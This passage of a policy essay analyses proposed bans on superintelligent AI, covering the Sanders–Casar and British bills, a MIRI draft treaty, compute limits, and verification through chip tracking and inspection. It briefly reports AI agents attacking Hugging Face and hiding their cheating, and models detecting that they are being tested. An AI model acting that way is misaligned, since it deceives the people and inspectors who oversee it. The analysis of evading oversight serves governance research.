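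Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire a single auditor to test all their models. The fourth option is a law requiring both the tests and the pause. A shared auditor would make bad results harder to hide, but companies could still leave the scheme. Only the law could reliably penalise a company that kept going, and it is also the option that best avoids antitrust problems.

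Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If carmakers agreed to delay a better engine, their customers could sue, and an agreement to delay a better AI model looks similar. The law also limits how far a trade association can punish its members, which King and Lenox give as one reason for Responsible Care's weakness. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties to cooperate, and antitrust law makes those penalties harder to adopt.

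Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September 2026, hoping to represent paying customers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed on the day of Amodei's essay to slow down, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. The subscribers also cite the July letter as a sign of earlier coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

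The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. Three executives praised an essay by a fourth, and none of them committed to a date, a limit or a penalty. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if the companies had adopted coordinated pausing and agreed when to stop. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage cooperation. An analysis in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already makes labs reluctant to work together on safety, whether or not their fear is justified, and that policymakers could protect such work more clearly.

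Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption before starting. Both may be right about different things, because companies run less legal risk when they warn each other about a dangerous flaw or agree on how to test for it than when they agree to hold back their products. Such exchanges could help labs that mainly lack trust in each other, but would not restrain a lab that expected to gain by racing alone.

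The antitrust waiver has powerful opponents. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. Trump has also rejected the calls for regulation. For now, that rules out the version of the scheme that the subscribers suing the companies say they could accept.

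## What exactly would a worldwide ban forbid?

A law that applied to every developer would avoid the antitrust problem and remove the reward for racing while others hold back. Its drafters would first have to decide what to forbid. Campaigners and legislators have given several answers since 2023.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs, voluntarily or under a government moratorium |
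| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Everyone |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and any system with one of six "precursor" traits | Permanently | People and companies under US law |
| The same bill's pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Until a new federal department has staff and rules | People and companies under US law |
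| British bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, automated AI research, and work that improves four dangerous skills | No end date | Anyone who does a substantial part of the work in Britain |

The 2023 letter, which called for a six-month halt, set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4". More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which cited the letter when it proposed a moratorium on data centres. The limit was probably clear enough for six months when few models came close to GPT-4, but a permanent law would have needed a way to measure how powerful a model is.

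The 2025 statement sets no end date for the prohibition. Both of its conditions for lifting the prohibition must be met, so neither public enthusiasm nor a favourable expert report would be enough alone. The scientific condition is harder to meet, because researchers would have to agree on the safety of something that nobody could legally build. They might reach agreement through mathematical proofs or experiments on weaker models. If they never agreed, the prohibition would be permanent in practice.

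Neither bill could stop anybody abroad by itself, but both would commit a government to seeking a worldwide ban. The American bill would have its new AI department work with the State Department on international agreements. The British bill would require the government to seek a treaty with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called directly for a treaty in June 2026, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI had already drafted an agreement. The two bills are still the best place to look for a definition, because a criminal court would have to apply theirs.

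### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar raised their threshold for superintelligence before they introduced their bill. Their 3 September summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the 23 September bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

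The earlier wording might have covered a model that went on sale the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Brockman had a product to promote, but a prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence that the ban applied to Astra.

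The later wording makes the case harder to prove. The reported definition does not specify which humans a model has to beat, or how to count tasks. Suppose a court tested a model on 100 tasks, and it beat the average adult on 85 of them but the best specialist on only 30. It would be a superintelligence compared with the average adult, but well short of one compared with specialists. The result would also depend on who chose the tasks. A list of mostly programming and mathematics would favour the model, while one with more long projects or dealings with people might not.

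This uncertainty matters less because the bill has a second, much wider prohibition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, including for use inside a company. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

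Models already in use have at least some of these traits. Most people would call Claude's 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's own training test a great acceleration. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the gain came from using AI in research. It's debatable whether a doubling is "great", but a court might not need to decide, since the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The deception criterion is even easier to meet. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, and a much weaker chatbot can mislead someone in a game.

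The ban on possession would reach beyond developers. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits would apparently possess a banned system, even if they only used it to summarise documents. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An individual could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving it.

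Reason objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. That objection is weak if the harm is irreversible, because punishment afterward would come too late. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which also apply before anyone has used the weapon. A better objection is that the bill is vague. A person facing 20 years in prison should be able to find out beforehand whether a model is legal, but experts disagree about what "could lead to" superintelligence.

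The sponsors do not deny that the bill would affect current models. Their announcement, quoted by Reason, described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar wanted Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control" and thought companies had already built some. The release also quotes past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt development, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

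Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The sponsors seem to plan to reconcile this with the list of traits by having the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so that a company could keep selling a model without them. It may be difficult to remove these capabilities without making the model worse at permitted tasks. A model has to find security flaws to repair them, and one that writes good software can also write software for training AI.

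The temporary pause has a clearer limit, since it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would begin immediately. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips running at 40 per cent of its rated speed passes 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and a cluster of 1,000 does so in between nine and ten months. The pause would therefore apply to many companies that are not at the frontier. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker.

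With a limit on operations, a developer can tell before a training run starts whether it is legal. But the limit forbids a weak model that used too many operations and permits a small one that learned to hack from a stronger model's outputs. The list of traits covers the right models but gives developers and courts no number to check.

The pause and the list also work poorly together. The department could grant charters for advanced systems only if they had none of the six traits, and a general-purpose model at the present frontier probably wouldn't qualify. Unless removing the traits works well, the permanent ban would leave the department with few frontier models to license.

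### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, online by May, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system to human intelligence.

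The definition in the May draft had barely changed by September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the introduced version, which replaces "capabilities" with "capability". The law firm's summary also matches the draft's main parts: controls on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek a global ban. Some of the draft's finer provisions may have changed.

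The British definition covers different systems from the American one. A model that surpassed every mathematician but could not hack, manipulate people or obtain weapons would probably be legal, but a specialised hacking program might not be. Anthropic's Mythos could write working attacks on most major operating systems without human guidance. If it could also shut down a power grid while evading the police, a prosecutor could argue that it was a superintelligence, even if it performed poorly at everything else. Defence lawyers would reply that evading the police for a while does not make them ineffective, but the draft lists "circumvent" as a separate ability, and any one of the listed abilities is enough.

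Sobel had earlier argued for an amendment with a narrower definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that definition as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, so a program that could only cripple British infrastructure might meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

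Nobody can directly test whether a model meets the British definition, because an inspector cannot let it attack the real army. Tests on a simulated government would leave doubt about the real one, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. A system that could defeat the authorities might also defeat their inspectors. An offence of developing such a system would have to rest on predictions, because there is nothing to test before the system exists.

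ControlAI's answer is to regulate what comes before superintelligence. Ministers would have to monitor computing power, and the main suppliers would keep registers of their customers. The draft also names four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

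A model has one of these precursor skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. The skills are much easier to test than the ability to defeat a state. For example, a tester can give a model a copy of a company's network and see whether it breaks in. The financial skill is broad, though. It includes running a business that earns enough to buy services or equipment, so a developer that trained an agent to manage an online shop by itself might be improving a precursor skill.

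The draft mainly forbids improving these skills, whereas the American bill would ban any model with the traits it describes. A British company could keep selling a model that was already good at hacking, unless ministers judged that the skill was near a level that threatened national security and ordered the company to stop. But work designed to produce a "material" improvement in any of the four skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Good intentions would be no defence, so a company could commit the offence by training a model to break into its clients' networks, even if the purpose was to help the clients repair the weaknesses.

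A developer could also commit the offence through recklessness. Suppose a company trains a new general-purpose model and then finds that it is much better at breaking into computers than the last one. Under the draft, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to do so. The prosecution would still have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have.

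The company's precautions would then matter a great deal. Ministers would have to set rules on filtering dangerous material out of training data and on not rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. Breaking a rule relevant to the risk would establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the company had followed every rule, the court would consider whether it had foreseen the risk or ignored warnings. The court would give no credit for extra precautions designed to manage a superintelligence instead of preventing one. Much of a typical safety framework would therefore be little help to the defence, because most of its safeguards begin after a model has become dangerous.

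An improvement would count as material if an expert considered it a "meaningful increase". Ministers could set numerical thresholds, but these would only be evidence, and an expert could disagree. New frontier models tend to be better than their predecessors at programming and working without supervision, both of which help with hacking. On a strict reading, the draft would therefore stop most frontier development in Britain long before anyone came near superintelligence.

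The draft contains some answers to this. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament why their precautions were adequate and no more restrictive than the threats required, and review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to its risk, and people who reported an accidental breach could receive protection if they had taken the proper measures. Sobel himself answers that superintelligence differs in kind from useful AI. In his speech, quoted by Pinsent Masons, he praised AI's "vast benefits" for science and medicine but said superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage". That distinction is clear at the extremes, but the draft's offences apply to the models in between, which are tools that are also getting better at hacking.

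The May draft also had at least one plain mistake. Its penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection about ministers' reviews instead of the offence. Parliament could easily correct that, but rewriting the list of skills would be harder, because a narrower list would let through more of the models that ControlAI is worried about.

### The ban on automated research

The British draft is most precise about AI that carries out AI research. It calls this a "precursor accelerant" and lists the activities covered, such as choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, making training data and designing AI chips. Anyone who intentionally worked towards having AI do a substantial part of this work with "material autonomy" would face the same penalties as someone developing superintelligence.

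An AI system has material autonomy if it meaningfully influences the goals or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. A developer could therefore let AI write nearly all its code, as Anthropic does, if its staff approved the plans first. This gives companies a clear rule, and inspectors could check the records of who approved what.

It also leaves a loophole. For the four skills, the draft does not count human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for research. A company might therefore stay within the law by having a researcher approve 200 experiments a day without understanding them. As AI research becomes harder for people to follow, more approvals are likely to be given this way.

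### Whether either bill could pass

The British bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Pinsent Masons, such private members' bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November.

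More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, Stan reports. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government had already said that a ban was not the "right approach", although it was considering narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In December 2025 a junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

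The Sanders–Casar bill has more prominent sponsors. Its backers also include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). But Congress has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

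The bill has also failed to win over some groups that share its sponsors' worries. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. This objection would be weaker against a ban that covered only superintelligence, but the list of traits gives it some force.

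In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, which he thought might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A skinny bill would need a definition closer to the British one, along with a rule about how well a person must understand an experiment before approving it.

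## Could a worldwide ban be verified?

Governments that joined a worldwide ban would want to know that the other members were keeping it. Inspectors can count a data centre's chips and work out how much training those chips could do, though they can't tell from outside how capable its models are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies on counting chips in this way. In November 2025 they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. They also warned that further progress in AI, some of which has since happened, could make it less effective.

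### The rules in the draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its main decisions. A technical body would run it from day to day. The rules for a developer would depend on the size of the training run:

- Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- For runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
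- Smaller runs would need no permission.

People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for safer work, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The draft's main limit of 10²⁴ training operations is strict enough that a developer could not legally train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 again, because that took about 3 × 10²⁴. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at ten times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

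These limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, put it in a declared site and send the technical body a register of the chips. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

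### What sixteen chips can do

With the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that half of this capacity goes to useful work, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, reaching a total of 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with a legal number of undeclared chips could therefore easily do a training run that needed permission, but would need a long time to finish a banned one.

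The 16-chip limit gives much less protection against further training of an existing model. At the same speed, the chips reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and many of them are open-weight. Since developers now get many of their improvements from post-training, a small group could improve somebody else's model a lot in ten weeks.

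Larger hidden sites could quickly exceed the main limit. The table uses the same speed per chip and compares the draft's limit with a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about what 100,000 chips would perform in 90 days under the more cautious assumptions used at the start. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 3 × 10²⁶ | How hard the site is to find |
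|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 5 weeks | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 11 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 95 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 600 years | Challenging |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but it would need about ten years to match a large frontier run. Checking that nobody is training a new frontier model is therefore much easier than checking that nobody has exceeded the limit. This is reassuring only as long as training a frontier model takes as many operations as it does now.

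### How better algorithms erode the limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in three years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as many today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵. By then, a run just within the draft's limit would produce a model that today takes more operations than the Sanders–Casar pause would allow.

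Threefold a year may be much too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. Its author, Anson Ho, sees an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. At tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match a run of 10²⁷ today, which is larger than the biggest run in the table. At twofold, it would match a run of only 8 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecast about twentyfold progress over the following year, with a range from twofold to two-hundredfold, for developers trying to match what others had already achieved.

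The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is newer than Ho's review but pools four older measures, three of which imply gains of 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. One of those covers only pre-training and another only image recognition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' general capabilities with the size of their training runs and puts the gain at about sixfold. Ho's tenfold estimate includes post-training, so it's probably the better guide to what a developer could do under a fixed limit, but it's also the least precise.

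The limit on undeclared chips weakens at the same rate. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s in August 2025 would have to fall to one H100 by early 2028 to give the same protection. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to fall below one H100 before then. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

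A ban might slow these gains. Ho thinks most of them come from better data, some of it written by stronger models. Under a ban, developers could still copy the best existing models, but there would be no new ones to copy. Some improvements also help much more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that runs of 10¹⁶ operations may have become only about 20 times more efficient over a decade, while an earlier study that ignored the size of the run implied 22,000 times. A secret project with few chips might therefore improve slowly. This is uncertain because the experiments behind the 2025 estimate stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, one-millionth of the draft's limit.

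The technical body's director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could restore the old limit by withholding approval, even if that limit had become too high.

### Finding the chips

Monitors could track new chips more easily than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the specialised memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that monitors could follow chips from these few factories even if dangerous models came to need far fewer of them. Thieves could still steal some chips in transit, and a theft would matter more if a small number were enough for a dangerous model.

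Governments would gain a lot by starting to keep records of AI chips well before a ban. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth is steady, chips sold in the last twelve months make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. A country that began keeping records a year before a ban would know where more than half of it had gone. The rest would still be a very large number of chips, and Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total.

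Public information about existing chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

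Governments can search sales and financial records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and require owners to report their chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Electricity records help find sites of a similar size. A much smaller site looks like any other building, employs few people and uses too little power to stand out.

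Investigators would start with sales records, which omit smuggled chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors away from those in military data centres. Ten thousand chips, or 0.05 per cent of Epoch's total, could finish an illegal run in little more than a day if they were in one place. No plausible count of the world's chips would be accurate enough to show that so few were missing, so investigators would have to find them by other means, such as an informer or the site's power use.

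Renting chips abroad would be a smaller problem for a ban than it is for export controls. A company that cannot buy chips can use those in another country's data centre over the internet. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor that data centre wherever its customers were, if the host country had joined. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that had not joined, and could also stop those countries from renting them.

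China's own chip industry is a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues note that it already makes some notable AI chips. If China joined the ban, monitors would have to work in its factories as well as in TSMC's, and other countries would need Chinese records to find the chips China had already made. If China did not join, it could add to a stock of untracked chips every year. Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about secret factories, because for the next few years any plant that can make frontier AI chips will be too large and complex to hide.

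Developers might also divide a training run among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that they could already exceed the draft's limit this way, and recommends limiting each undeclared site's memory as well as its computing power. Scher and colleagues' definition of a group of chips includes such a memory limit. A memory limit would make it harder to divide a run this way, but inspectors would still depend on chip records and informers to discover one.

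### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to distinguish legal work from illegal training. The draft would let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so a busy data centre would not be suspicious in itself.

Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips, installing tamper-proof cameras and checking that nothing left the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. If inspectors still could not rule out illegal training, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This is the most dependable method, but the country would also lose the use of those chips for legal work.

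Another method could be ready fairly soon. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group a connection to everything else that is fast enough to send out text but too slow to join a large training run easily. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment. The method would work less well if researchers found ways to train models with less communication, so the draft would restrict research on that.

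Less intrusive methods need more development. Inspectors could measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic without seeing its code, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would reliably expose a government trying to disguise its work. The owner could instead declare every computing job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check whether the results matched. For the reruns, inspectors would need a computing centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, which would be hard to set up.

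Engineers could also build checks into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. It would sign its answers with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand a determined government would take two to five years to develop, and another one or two years to add to existing chips. They knew of no significant progress in the year before they wrote.

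Most of these checks cover only declared sites. A government that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between two countries that distrust each other. A refusal would make the other country suspicious, and it would still have its spies and satellites, but it wouldn't get the proof that an inspection could provide.

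The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to leave in use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing work on superintelligence. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. If a model can do AI research, inspectors have to check how people use it, as well as which models they train. Checking use is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

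A developer also could not prove that it had deleted such a model. Developers make many copies during training, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. If the model were open-weight, deleting all the developer's copies would not stop people from running downloaded ones on groups of chips too small for the draft to cover.

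### Checking research

The draft restricts research because controls on chips would become useless if algorithms improved enough. The restrictions cover four kinds of work: methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, ways to train models across scattered sites, new ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

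Research would be hard to monitor because inspectors can't count ideas, and researchers can test many of them with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these with less computing power than eight H100s, and the draft would leave twice that much unmonitored. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

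Larger experiments are easier to notice. Many ideas work in a small test but fail in a large model, so researchers need more chips to be sure a method works. Some would be tempted to develop a method in secret and then use it on a bigger, declared site. Inspectors there could compare the training code with the list of approved techniques, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. They would miss a project that used only secret sites, but that project could not use the world's largest data centres.

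Inspectors could also monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, watch for several leaving their jobs at once, and place auditors at their former employers. But people can lie in interviews, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

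Whistleblowers could reveal what interviews miss. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A big project would have many potential informants, but a small group of researchers who believed in their work might have none.

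A ban would discourage even research that inspectors could not see. Most researchers and investors obey the law, and Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take at least ten years. The draft's limits would then last much longer than the earlier calculations suggest. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and domestic law enforcement would not deter a government from running its own secret programme.

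Automated research could make verification even harder. A government with a capable enough model and some hidden chips would need few human researchers, so there would be few people to interview or turn into informants. On declared chips, software could scan users' requests to a model and flag restricted research. Companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, but users can disguise their requests, and a company would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that it was scanning everything.

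Scher's paper lists 28 ways of checking on research or preventing it. Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering with little preparation, but several methods that depend on monitoring chips need substantial development first. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify research restrictions, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

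### Was Brookings right?

Brookings said that violations of a short American pause would be almost impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Under such a pause, companies and universities would probably certify their own compliance. Brookings pointed out that the government had no easy way even to list the organisations that should do so, and lacked the staff and technology to check their answers. This was a fair criticism of that pause, but the draft agreement would give governments a register of chips and inspectors at every declared site.

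Brookings' contrast between computing power and uranium holds for 16 chips, and inspectors would probably never find everyone who misused that few. The equipment for a new frontier model is much harder to get and hide. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A government could not easily hide the construction from satellites, and the chips would have to come from a handful of factories.

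Brookings' exception for whistleblowers is also a large one, because a secret project on this scale would need builders, engineers, suppliers and researchers, any of whom could reveal it.

However, the objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve. A site with 1,000 chips would now need about ten years to do the work of a large frontier run. If efficiency continued to improve tenfold a year, a year from now the same work would take it about one year. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail when dangerous models need fewer chips. They think inspectors could still control declared sites and new chips at that point. With the methods of 2026, verification would probably expose an attempt to train a frontier model from scratch. It would be much less likely to expose a run just over 10²⁴ operations, or further training of a downloaded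 model.

### How much warning inspectors would give

Even if inspectors catch a cheat, the other governments need time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding computing power, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance if it secretly started again.

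In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years into the pause. The leader has to monitor more closely as this period shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. If both countries also did matching safety research that the other could verify, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

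These figures are illustrations, and their assumptions are open to question. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whereas Epoch's figure for chip sales implies about nine months, which would let an agreement last longer. But the best Chinese models may be less than six months behind the American ones, which would leave the leader less time to respond. To make an agreement last longer, the draft would let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world's factories make each year, so that companies could replace old chips without building up a large reserve that either country could use to break out.

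## What do earlier bans on technologies show?

Since 1945 governments have agreed to ban or limit several dangerous technologies, with very different results. The Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention for as long as it was a member. Comparing these cases helps show which conditions a worldwide ban on AI development would need.

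### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and no country could veto penalties for cheating. The Americans would give up their own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first and to keep its own veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. That autumn a committee of scientists advised the US government not to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead, partly because the Soviet Union might build one anyway, and by 1955 both countries had tested one.

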